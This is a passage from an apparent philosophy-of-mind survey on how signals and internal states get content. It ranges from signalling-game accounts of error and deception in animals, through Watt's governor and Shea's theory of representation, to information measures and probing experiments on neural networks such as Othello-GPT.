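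⟨log₂(0.91/0.5), log₂(0.09/0.5)⟩ ≈ ⟨+0.86, −2.46⟩ bits.

The lookout coughs only for leopards, so a cough makes an eagle impossible and a leopard certain. Its vector is ⟨−∞, +1⟩.

Skyrms also wanted to account for the kind of content a sentence has, such as "there is a leopard". He defines it as the set of states that the signal doesn't rule out. The cough means "leopard" because it rules out eagles. The bark rules out nothing, so it has no content of this kind. A lookout that barks at a leopard therefore tells the forager nothing false, even if the forager comes to harm in the bushes.

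Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* shows that no signal can be false on Skyrms's definition, because a signal rules out a state only if nobody ever sends it in that state. His more flexible measure therefore has the same problem with error as Dretske's strict one.

Birch, for reasons that go back to Dretske, objects to the proposal that a signal rules out any state whose probability it lowers to, say, 10 per cent or less. Under this proposal, the bark would mean "eagle" and would be false for leopards. But suppose that a call makes it 91 per cent likely that the predator is an eagle and, independently, 91 per cent likely that it is to the north. The call would then mean that the predator is an eagle and also that it is to the north, but not that there is an eagle to the north, because the chance that both are true is only 83 per cent. Errors also add up along a chain of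 signals, so one signal could reliably indicate a second, which reliably indicates an eagle, without itself reliably indicating the eagle.

Skyrms's vector also leaves out what the receiver does. If every forager climbed at a bark and hid at a cough, which would almost always be the wrong response, the calls would have the same vectors as before.

### The nearest perfect code

Birch keeps Skyrms's measure but proposes that a signal means what it would indicate at the *separating equilibrium* nearest to the population's present condition. In a separating equilibrium, each state has its own signal, and nobody ever mixes them up. For the monkeys, the nearest one is the code in which lookouts bark for eagles only. The bark therefore means "eagle", and a lookout that barks at a leopard sends a false signal.

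Birch revives Stampe's appeal to ideal conditions, but he uses the mathematics of the game to identify them. His definition also doesn't require a history of selection, so a population that formed by chance, like Swampman, would have meaningful calls as long as the same equilibrium was nearest.

He tests the proposal on John Maynard Smith's Philip Sidney game, in which a donor decides whether to give water to a relative who may be needy or healthy. Suppose that water is worth 0.9 to a needy sibling and 0.35 to a healthy one, that the sibling loses 0.1 by asking, and that the donor loses 0.4 by giving. Siblings count each other's gains and losses at half value. A healthy sibling who gets water by asking gains 0.35 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.05, so a code in which only the needy ask can't last.

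The population can instead reach a *hybrid equilibrium*. In an example where half the siblings are needy, all the needy ones ask, 22 per cent of the healthy ones also ask, and donors give water to two askers in three. Biologists are inclined to say that the healthy askers are lying, but Skyrms's definition gives asking no content that could be false, because asking rules out neither condition. Birch determines the content by looking for the smallest change that would make honesty stable. Here, raising the cost of asking from 0.1 to 0.15 would be enough to make only the needy ask. Asking therefore means "I am needy", and it is false when a healthy sibling does it. The opposite code, in which the healthy signal and the needy stay silent, is much further away, because it would require a negative cost of asking if the other numbers stayed fixed.

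Sometimes no separating equilibrium is clearly the nearest, as Birch admits. Suppose there are 100 states and 99 signals, with one signal covering the last two states. Adding a signal would make perfect codes possible, but nothing determines which of the two states the new signal would stand for. By Birch's definition, none of the 99 signals then has a definite content, although 98 of them indicate their states perfectly. In other cases the definition seems too generous. In a population where eagles are so common that foragers ignore all calls, a bark could still mean "eagle" if most lookouts happened to use it that way, because the nearest perfect code would also pair barks with eagles.

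He also raises the *partition problem*. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call for a cheetah. This call is an error if the model counts leopards and cheetahs as separate states, but true if it counts them as one state, "large cat", in which case the monkeys may already have a perfect code. The game gives the modeller no basis for choosing between these options. One suggestion is to merge two states if they have the same payoffs whatever the players do. That would merge flies with other equally nourishing specks in the frog's pond and separate both from lead pellets, which is roughly Millikan's answer. But a large fly feeds a frog better than a small one, so applying this rule strictly would produce a separate state for almost every fly.

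### What keeps a signal in use

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, accept Skyrms's measure as one kind of content and add another, which they call *functional content*. It depends on which states help to keep the sender and receiver using the signal as they do. A signal has functional content only if a selection process such as evolution or learning keeps the system at an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to that signal than to at least one other.

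To calculate it, we find each player's *baseline*, the average payoff they would get if the receiver ignored all signals and did whatever was best on average. We then look for states in which the sender uses the signal and both players do better than their baselines. For each of these states, we multiply the smaller of the two gains by the probability of the state given the signal. Then we scale the results to add up to 1.

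Suppose that lookouts bark at 10 per cent of leopards only because they can't see well at dusk, so that neither monkey could do better by changing its rule. A forager who ignored the calls would score 0.5 on average. When she hides after a bark, both monkeys score 1 if the predator is an eagle and 0 if it is a leopard. Only the successes with eagles keep the practice going, so the functional content of the bark is ⟨1, 0⟩, or "eagle", and a bark at a leopard is false. This is a numerical version of Millikan's point that the successes, however rare, fix what a signal means.

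The method can give odd results when there are too few signals. One of their examples has three equally likely states but only two signals, and both players get the same payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The sender uses signal M1 in states 1 and 2 and signal M2 in state 3. The receiver responds to M1 with act 1 and to M2 with act 3, which is the best they can do with two signals. Without signals, the receiver would always choose act 3, for an average payoff of 4. Act 1 yields 7 in state 1 but only 4 in state 2, which is no better than that average. The functional content of M1 is therefore just "state 1".

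It seems to follow that M1 is false in state 2, although the sender has made no mistake and has no better signal. Shea and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they say that the first false signal appears in a later example. A small change in payoff would also change the result. If act 1 had a payoff of 4.1 in state 2, M1 would mean "state 1 or state 2" and would be true in both. The underlying numbers would change much less, from ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ to about ⟨0.97, 0.03, 0⟩, so the trouble comes from turning a matter of degree into a sentence.

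A signal can also lack functional content when communication is perfect. In some versions of the Philip Sidney game, only the needy ask and donors always respond, but asking lowers payoffs so much that both players would do better without signals. Neither player does better than the baseline, so asking has no functional content. Birch, however, thinks asking clearly means "I am needy". Shea and colleagues suggest comparing the players' payoffs with those of nearby, worse arrangements, but do not settle the matter.

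### When the sender gains from a false signal

Most of the games so far give both players the same payoffs, but males and females may want different things. Shea and colleagues use such a case to define deception. A male is of high or low quality and can make a display. A female scores 2 if she mates with a high-quality male, 0 if she mates with a low-quality male, and 1 if she refuses. A male scores 2 if she mates with him and 1 if she refuses. Making the display lowers his score by ¼ if he is of high quality and by ½ if he is of low quality.

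In the equilibrium they describe, every high-quality male displays, a third of the low-quality males do too, and females accept half of the males that display. The numbers imply that a quarter of the males are high-quality. Of every 200 males, 50 high-quality and 50 low-quality males display, and the females mate with 25 of each. A low-quality male who displays gets 1½ on average, minus the cost of ½, which leaves him with 1, the same as if he didn't display.

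Skyrms's vector for the display is about ⟨+1, −0.58⟩, which rules out nothing. But a female does better than her baseline of 1 only with a high-quality male, so the functional content of the display is "high quality". The 50 poor males that display send a false signal. By the definition of Shea and colleagues, the 25 who are accepted deceive the female, because she acts on a false signal to his benefit and her cost, and the 25 who are refused only attempt to deceive. (On average the females gain nothing from the displays. Their gains from good males exactly cancel their losses from poor ones, so they have no reason to stop responding and no reason to start.)

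Skyrms applies the word "deception" more widely. In a game he discusses, the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with an act that gives her a payoff of 8 in either state. If she knew which state it was, she could get 10, but the sender's payoff would then fall from 10 to 2. Skyrms counts this as deception because in state 1 the signal raises the probability of state 2. Shea and colleagues object that the signal means "state 1 or state 2", which is true whenever it is sent, so the sender is only withholding information. A lookout with too few calls to distinguish every state would also raise the probability of states other than the actual one, without exploiting anyone. Martínez similarly objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that Skyrms's theory classifies some perfectly cooperative uses of a signal as manipulative.

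Signals can carry information even when the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, ran a computer search through games in which sending a signal does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and measured how far the two players' preferences agreed. The more they agreed, the larger the share of games with at least one equilibrium in which signals carried information. A few games had such an equilibrium even when the players had no common interest at all. In a follow-up that simulated evolution, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, found that common interest also strongly predicted how much information passed between the players, again with rare exceptions. These results describe the range of possible games, and the games animals play may not be typical of them.

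Within one body, the sender and receiver have nearly the same interests. A frog's eye can't benefit from misleading its tongue, because both die if the frog starves. A false signal between them is therefore more likely to come from a mistake or from too few signals than from deceit.

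## What is added when the system itself uses the correspondence?

In a signalling game, a signal matters because a receiver acts on it. But most machines contain parts that respond to other parts without representing anything. Pulling a rifle's trigger releases the firing pin, which strikes the cartridge. The pin's movement correlates with the pull, and the cartridge responds to the movement, but this chain of causes explains the shot completely, so saying that the pin represents the pull would add nothing.

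The philosopher William Ramsey has challenged anyone who calls a state a representation to show what this explains that calling it a cause does not. Showing that the state has a useful effect isn't enough. Dretske thought that a state represents a condition if it came to control behaviour because it indicated that condition. According to Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Ramsey objected that this definition counts too many things as representations.

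### The steam-engine governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. When the flywheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the flywheel slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

The angle of the governor's arms tracks the engine's speed, and the valve responds to the angle. In 1995 Tim van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed, and in 1998 William Bechtel replied. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) reviews the exchange. Van Gelder compared the governor with a computer doing the same job. The computer would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate a new valve setting, and start again. It would need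 a symbol for the speed, but the governor has no symbols and no separate steps.

Van Gelder thought that if the angle were a representation, the best explanation of the governor would include that fact. Bechtel replied that people see the connection between angle and speed so easily that they leave it out, but that nobody can understand why the governor works without taking the angle to stand in for the speed. Bechtel's reply doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge. To understand the governor, we have to know that the angle increases with the speed and that the valve closes as the angle increases. Both are causal facts, and similar facts explain how the rifle works.

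Van Gelder also argued that a correlation isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but pointed out that the valve in the Watt governor uses the angle of the arms as an indicator of engine speed. However, if "uses as an indicator" only means "responds to", then a gun's cartridge also uses the firing pin as an indicator that the trigger was pulled.

Van Gelder added that, strictly, the angle and the speed don't even correlate, because the arms take time to move. Bechtel answered that a state can misrepresent and still be a representation. Suppose the flywheel speeds up from 100 to 110 turns a minute while the arms are still at the angle for 100. The angle is briefly false if it represents the present speed, but true if it represents the speed a moment ago. We take it to represent the present speed because Watt built the governor to control that speed, so the standard of correctness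 comes from his purpose, as a thermometer's comes from its manufacturer's.

Van Gelder's last argument was that the angle and the speed continually affect each other in a way too subtle for the ordinary idea of representation to describe. Bechtel saw no reason why a state that changes along with something can't represent it.

Hutson thinks that people resist Bechtel's view because the arms *force* the valve to close, whereas we expect a representation to work by carrying information. He replies that the force is incidental, because many other devices, such as an electric sensor and a motor, could close the valve at the same speeds. He proposes that an element is a representation if we can separate its informational content from the way it is built. But an electric switch could also replace the link between a rifle's trigger and its cartridge, so the firing pin would again count as a representation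 under this test. Hutson admits that we almost have to go out of our way to see the arm angle as a representation.

### Relations that a system exploits

Shea accepts that what happens inside a system always has a complete causal explanation, but he thinks we need content to explain how the system manages to bring about results in the world around it.

His theory starts from what he calls *task functions*. Reaching a result is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must reach the result robustly, meaning from a range of starting points and in a range of conditions. The result must also have been stabilised, because natural selection favoured it, because the system learned it from feedback, or because it helped the system to persist. (People can also design a task function into a machine, but Shea sets this case aside because it depends on the designer's own thoughts.)

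Suppose a robot on a straight track has to recharge its battery. One internal register, r, varies with the robot's position. Another, t, changes at random until the robot finds the charger, and then keeps its value. The robot subtracts r from t and drives according to the difference, stopping when it is zero. If the charger is at 8 metres and the robot is at 5, then t is 8, r is 5, and the robot moves forward 3 metres.

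Reaching the charger is now a task function, because the robot can do it from anywhere on the track and recharging has stabilised the behaviour. The robot succeeds because r correlates with its position and t with the charger's, so Shea says that r and t represent those positions. If a fault makes r one metre too high, the robot stops at 7 metres and fails because r misrepresents its position.

The register r also correlates with activity in the sensors that feed it and, if a lamp stands at one end of the track, with the brightness of the light. These correlations explain the robot's success only if we add that sensor activity, or brightness, correlates with position, whereas the correlation with position explains it directly. Shea counts only *unmediated* correlations, those that explain success without such an intermediate step. This is his answer to the distality problem. By the same reasoning,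 the frog's state represents nutritious flying things, because its correlation with small, dark things explains the frog's success only if we add that nutritious flying things tend to be small and dark.

It remains indeterminate whether the register t represents where the charger is or where something worth reaching is. Nothing the robot does or encounters distinguishes the two, and Shea thinks we shouldn't posit a difference in our theory.

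His theory also deals better with systems that have no past than theories that require natural selection do. If an earthquake in a workshop threw together an identical robot, its registers would represent nothing at first. After it had recharged a few times, its registers would have content, because reaching the charger would have helped it to persist. On theories that require natural selection, Swampman's states would still have no content after a long life of learning.

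### What content adds to a list of causes

According to Shea, content adds something when one internal state connects many different causes with many different movements. A monkey can choose the larger of two groups whether it sees or hears them, and it can reach for its choice with many different movements. Saying that a state in the monkey's brain represents the number of things in a group covers all these patterns of light, sound and muscle activity, which a list of causes would treat separately. Shea compares this to watching a teenager play a game on a phone. The thumb movements seem to have no pattern, but they make sense to someone who can see the screen.

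The rifle has no such variety, since the pin moves in one way and has one effect. Shea also denies that the magnetic bacterium, at least as philosophers usually describe it, represents anything. Selection has stabilised its movement towards oxygen-free water, but the cell doesn't reach that water robustly.

Watt's governor falls somewhere in between. It holds the engine's speed steady under different loads and steam pressures, so it is somewhat robust. But the arm angle depends on the speed in only one way and affects the engine in only one way, so calling the angle a representation explains little more than calling it a cause. Shea says much the same of his simple robot, and accepts that the explanatory value of content comes in degrees.

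Knowing what a system's states represent also helps predict how errors spread. Suppose a visual system registers the colour and movement of small patches and then combines them to work out how whole surfaces are moving. A mistake about a patch's colour can lead to a mistake about a surface's movement, but a mistake at the later stage leaves the earlier one unaffected if signals travel only forwards. The causal chain already implies that a disturbance travels forwards. Knowing the contents lets us also predict that the system's later answer will be the one that would have been reasonable if the patch had really been that colour.

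A critic could keep all these explanations and drop the word "representation", speaking only of correlation, robustness and stabilisation. Shea replies that a critic who treats these separately misses that they tend to occur together and so support predictions, while one who recognises the combination disagrees only about its name. Shea's reply seems right for the monkey, but it means that Ramsey's challenge has to be met case by case.

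### How use rules out cheap mappings

A system can also exploit a structural match. Structural representations represent things by being similar to them in structure, and Facchin describes them as increasingly attractive to philosophers of cognitive science. Artiga (2026) explains that their defenders, including Ramsey, contrast them with mere detectors and treat the use of a structural match as a central case of representation. The arm angle is only a detector by this standard.

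Structural matches are easy to construct, as Newman showed. Vervet monkeys, for example, make different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. We can define a relation that holds between the eagle call and the leopard call, the leopard call and the snake call, and the eagle call and the snake call. The order of the calls then matches the order of the predators' heights.

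Three predators make nine ordered pairs, counting each predator paired with itself, and a relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible relations among the predators. Height is only one of these, and every one has a counterpart among the calls. The monkeys use none of these matches, because a listener responds to one call at a time and doesn't compare it with the others. The calls get their content from their correlations with predators.

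For a structural match to fix content, Shea requires that:

1. processes in the system respond systematically to the relation between its internal states;
2. the corresponding things and relation in the world matter to the system's task functions;
3. the match helps to explain, without an intermediate step, how the system performs those functions.

A rat's brain meets these conditions. Each *place cell* in its hippocampus fires when the rat is in a certain place. As the rat explores, the cells for neighbouring places become linked, so that activity in one tends to follow activity in the other. The brain uses these links to find short routes to food. The links also match countless other relations between places, but only their match with nearness explains how the rat finds short routes.

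Pebbles scattered on a parade ground match the towns and rivers of India under some mapping, but nobody can use them to find a town. The Survey of India's maps took enormous labour because people had to be able to see the distances on them, and those distances had to match ones that mattered to the colonial government. Thobani's rock matched the waves only because he grouped its states to fit them. That match is as unusable as the pebbles, because nothing responds to which group the rock is in.

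Shea adds that the relation between the internal states must exist independently of how the system reacts to them. Otherwise we could call two symbols "close" whenever the system reacts to them similarly, and any look-up table would have a structural match with the world. Honeybee dances vary systematically with the direction of the nectar, but a follower uses one dance at a time, so Shea thinks the dance has content through correlation and not through a structural match.

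### Running without the thing modelled

A stronger requirement is that a model be *decouplable*, so that it can run and guide action while cut off from the thing it models. That would let a system anticipate events, which is what people wanted internal models for. The governor isn't decouplable. If its spindle loses its connection to the flywheel, the arms drop, and their angle no longer depends on the engine. The bicycle's suspension spring isn't decouplable either, for the same reason.

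Weaker versions of the demand allow some contact with the world. In an example that Shea takes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, a driverless car carries a card with a slot cut in it, and a pin running along the slot steers the car according to the slot's bends. The car's wheels pull the card along as they turn, so the pin reaches each bend in the slot as the car reaches the same bend in the track. The car has no sensors for the track's walls, and once someone has started it in the right place, the only input it gets from the ground is how far it has moved.

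The car exploits the match between the slot and the track because it doesn't detect where it is. If it constantly sensed its position, the pin's position would correlate with the car's, and the car wouldn't be using the match. So on Shea's account, a system needs some independence from its senses to use a structural match, but not to use a correlation. The robot's register t keeps its value while the charger is out of range, but r follows the sensors from moment to moment, and Shea counts both as representations.

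A still weaker version of the decoupling requirement is that a state must outlast the signal that produced it. Even this is too strong for representations in general, because what someone sees while looking at a cup depends on the light reaching her eyes at that moment. It would be more reasonable to require it of models but not of perceptual states. Decoupling also isn't enough without use, since two pendulum clocks in different towns are decoupled but neither models the other.

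### What the senses don't already contain

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, made a measure out of this weakest demand. They follow the philosopher John Haugeland, for whom a representation stands in for something that the system's senses no longer reflect. Their example of what to exclude is a digital camera, whose internal state is just a copy of what reaches its sensor. If E is the state of the world, M the system's internal state and S the state of its sensors, their measure is

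R = I(E; M | S) = H(M | S) − H(M | E, S).

This is the information that the internal state shares with the world *given* the sensors. It is zero if the internal state only copies the sensors.

Suppose the world contains one fixed bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. A device reads it twice, and each reading has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the device keeps the first reading while its sensor shows the second, the two readings agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Someone who knows only the second reading therefore has 0.90 bits of uncertainty about the first. Someone who also knows the true bit has 0.72 bits, because the first reading may still be wrong. The difference, R, is 0.18 bits. For a device that only copies its current reading, R is 0.

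The stored reading alone shares 0.28 bits with the world, but the current reading already supplies 0.10 of them, so the stored reading adds the other 0.18 bits.

The measure R doesn't depend on use. For the stored reading, R is 0.18 bits even if nothing acts on it, and for the camera, R is positive if it has saved a photograph of a house and now points at a tree. R can also be positive when the internal state has no connection with the thing in question. Suppose a camera points left or right at random, an object is equally likely to be on either side, and the sensor shows only whether the object is in view. A record of where the camera points shares no information with the object's position. Combined with the sensor reading, however, the record determines which side the object is on, so R is one bit, even though the record seems to be about the camera and not the object.

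Marstaller and colleagues tried to show that R still reflects function by evolving simulated agents and checking whether the better ones had higher R. Each agent moves along the bottom row of a grid 20 squares wide and 20 high. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and the agent has to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. It has four upward-looking sensors with a gap of two units in the middle. Most single readings are consistent with either size of block, so the agent has to compare readings from different moments to succeed.

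The researchers evolved two kinds of controller, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. One was an artificial neural network, and the other was a network of logic gates, which they call a Markov brain. They did 200 runs with each kind of controller. In each run, a population of 100 went through 10,000 generations of selection and mutation, and each agent faced all 80 combinations of block and starting position. To calculate R, they described the world by four bits, which recorded whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was large or small, and which way it was moving.

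| | Markov brains | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a perfect score | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 (best: 77 of 80 blocks) |
| Average R over the generations | Rose further | Rose |
| Correlation between R and success at the end of the runs | 0.55 | −0.10 (not significant) |

Average R rose with average success for both kinds of controller. But among the neural networks that had finished evolving, those with more R did no better. In an earlier experiment with neural networks whose wiring couldn't evolve, R stayed roughly constant while success increased. The researchers suggest that the neural networks had more trouble storing information. Because some agents improved without gaining R, R isn't a general measure of how well a system uses information about its world.

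Other results do suggest that the Markov brains acted on what they had stored. As they evolved, their movements came to depend less on the previous step's sensor readings, and their internal states shared the most information with the state of the world two steps earlier, which is about how long it takes to see which way a block is moving. But this evidence is correlational. A direct test would change the stored state and see whether the agent's behaviour changed, as in the experiments on trained networks.

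Like mutual information, R also stays the same if a network swaps its states for large and small blocks, so it doesn't capture error.

### Scrambling the correlation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, test whether a system uses its correlation with its environment by asking whether it would survive as well if an intervention removed that correlation. They call the correlation that it needs *semantic information*.

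Some birds hide food and remember where, so each bird's memory correlates with the forest it lives in. If every bird were moved to a randomly chosen forest, the birds and the forests would be the same as before, and only the correlation between them would be gone. After a year, more of the birds would have starved than if they had stayed, so the correlation was helping to keep them alive. By contrast, moving rocks between fields makes no difference to how many crumble within a year, and moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean makes little difference to how many last another hour.

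They start with the joint distribution p(x, y) of system and environment and replace it with p(x)p(y), which makes the two independent. Without changing the dynamics, they run both versions forward for a chosen time and compare the system's *viability*. They measure viability by negative entropy, because a living thing must stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its matter could take. The value of the information is the drop in viability when the correlation is removed.

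Some of the correlation may not matter, so they also scramble just part of it. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be at any of the five, and the agent knows where it is, which gives it log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat food up to one step away, so it needs to know if the food is at location 1 or location 5, but not which of the middle three locations it is at. Scrambling the information about which of those three has the food therefore does the agent no harm. This leaves three cases (location 1, the middle three, and location 5) with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which amount to 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent.

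A similar method applies to information that a system gathers as it goes along. A bacterium swimming towards food continually needs new information about its surroundings, and one can scramble that information in the same way. The two measures can therefore give opposite results for the device with its two readings. Suppose the device's survival depends on guessing the bit correctly.

| What the device does | R, as Marstaller and colleagues define it | Loss of viability if the information it gathers is scrambled |
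|---|---|---|
| Stores the first reading and never acts on it | 0.18 bits | None |
| Copies the current reading and acts on it | 0 | Some |
| Stores the first reading and acts on it | 0.18 bits | Some |

The scrambling test detects use, which R does not, but a system can also use information in ways that don't help it survive. Shea mentions rats that learn to press a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which does nothing for their survival. On his theory, pressing the lever becomes a task function, so the states that guide it can have content. By the scrambling test, a rat's information about the lever would not be semantic if scrambling it made no difference to the rat's viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the result also depends on the researcher's choice of viability measure, timescale, and boundary between system and environment. They suggest ways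 of making some of these choices more objective.

They also define the content of a system's state as the probability of each state of the environment given that state, after scrambling everything that doesn't matter. If the agent's target is location 2, the content is that the food is at 2, 3 or 4, each with a one-in-three chance. This is more selective than ordinary mutual information, but the probabilities are the true ones for the whole population of agents, so one agent's slip doesn't make them false. In the same way, a bark at a leopard wasn't false on Skyrms's definition. If the system has two sources of food and can reach only one, information about either is enough, so the method gives two equally good contents.

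Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that information misrepresents the world when it lowers viability, as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. But we can also describe that bacterium as sensing the food correctly and responding badly, and the information has negative value under either description. The value is also an average, so a bird whose memory is usually reliable has valuable information even on the day it digs in the wrong place.

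Importance also doesn't guarantee that a state is about anything. Suppose hermit crabs live in shells that fit them, so a crab's size correlates with the size of its shell. If we swapped the shells at random, many crabs would end up in shells too small to hide in or too heavy to carry, and some would die. By the scrambling test, the crabs have semantic information about their shells. Yet a crab's size isn't a representation of its shell, and a crab that has outgrown its shell hasn't made a mistake about it.

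## How can one tell whether a neural network represents a feature or only correlates with it?

Researchers can experiment on a trained neural network more easily than on a population of birds. They can record every number the network computes between its input and its output, change any of those numbers, and see what happens to the output. Recording the numbers can show that the network carries information about a feature, but researchers have to change them to find out whether the network uses that information.

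### Reading a network with a probe

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, called its activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a feature of the input from these numbers. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. To test whether its first layer carries information about the input's language, we record that layer's activations for many sentences, train a probe on some of them to tell English from French, and test it on the rest. If the probe does much better than chance, the activations carry information about the language.

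A probe's success at decoding a feature from a network's activations proves little about whether the network represents that feature. The network computes its activations from the input, so they can't carry more information about the feature than the input does. If a layer preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe can extract from that layer anything that can be worked out from the input. The probe may then be computing the feature itself, even if the network doesn't represent it.

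*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They also trained the same probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

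| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each tag and picks the tag with the highest sum. All three probes read parts of speech equally well, but the largest is almost as good at memorising arbitrary tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

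Random tags are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74 per cent on them and so looked unselective, although other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for learning random tags. Activations that make words easy to tell apart also make the tags easier to memorise.

The right control depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a chain of reasoning will give the right result when patched in elsewhere. States from early positions in the chain succeed more often than states from late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles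 the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with two others. The *floor* is how well some simple part of the input predicts the feature, and the *ceiling* is how well the whole input predicts it. The useful number is then

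(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained networks to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On a different kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The adjusted score, which measures how far the probe's score lies between the floor and the ceiling, therefore went from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data were less informative, but the network extracted as large a share of the information as before. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth, and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

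A feature can pass all these tests without affecting the output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a network "genuinely encodes" a property, which is right only if "encodes" means the information is present and easy to extract. Garg's method doesn't test causal use either, and Garg cites Ravichander et al. (2021) for the point that a network need not use what a probe can decode.

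### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The network, Othello-GPT, treats each of the 60 squares on which players can move as a word. Nothing in its input described the rules or the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether the network had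 memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time on the trained network, not much better than 27 per cent on an untrained one. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent on the trained network, against 25 per cent on an untrained one.

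*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that these nonlinear probes computed the board themselves. The probes failed on the untrained network, which partly answers this concern because it shows that they can't reconstruct the board from just any trace of the moves. But training might have put the moves into a form the probes could use more easily, without making the network compute the board.

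In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether an Othello disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, whereas linear probes that predicted whether a disc was black or white never got above 75 per cent.

Suppose one number in the network is high when the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move. Because the players alternate, a high number means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. No fixed weight on that number gives the colour, so a probe for colour has to combine it with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Once you know whose turn it is, "mine or yours" and "black or white" carry the same information, so mutual information couldn't have shown which of the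 two the network was using.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer version of the network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds more structure by replacing the separate probes for each square with probes that treat squares and colours as distinct concepts.

### Changing the board inside the network

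Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses this information by changing it. They gave the network part of a game, chose a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information from before the change. If the network uses its record of the board, its predictions should fit the altered board.

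In each case, they counted as errors the illegal moves that the network predicted and the legal moves that it missed. Measured against the altered board, the network's original predictions contained 2.68 errors on average, and its predictions after the change contained 0.12. In another thousand cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards can't have appeared in training, so a memorised list of boards and moves wouldn't explain the network's success.

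Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler change. At each layer, they added a multiple of the direction in the activations that their probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no change, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

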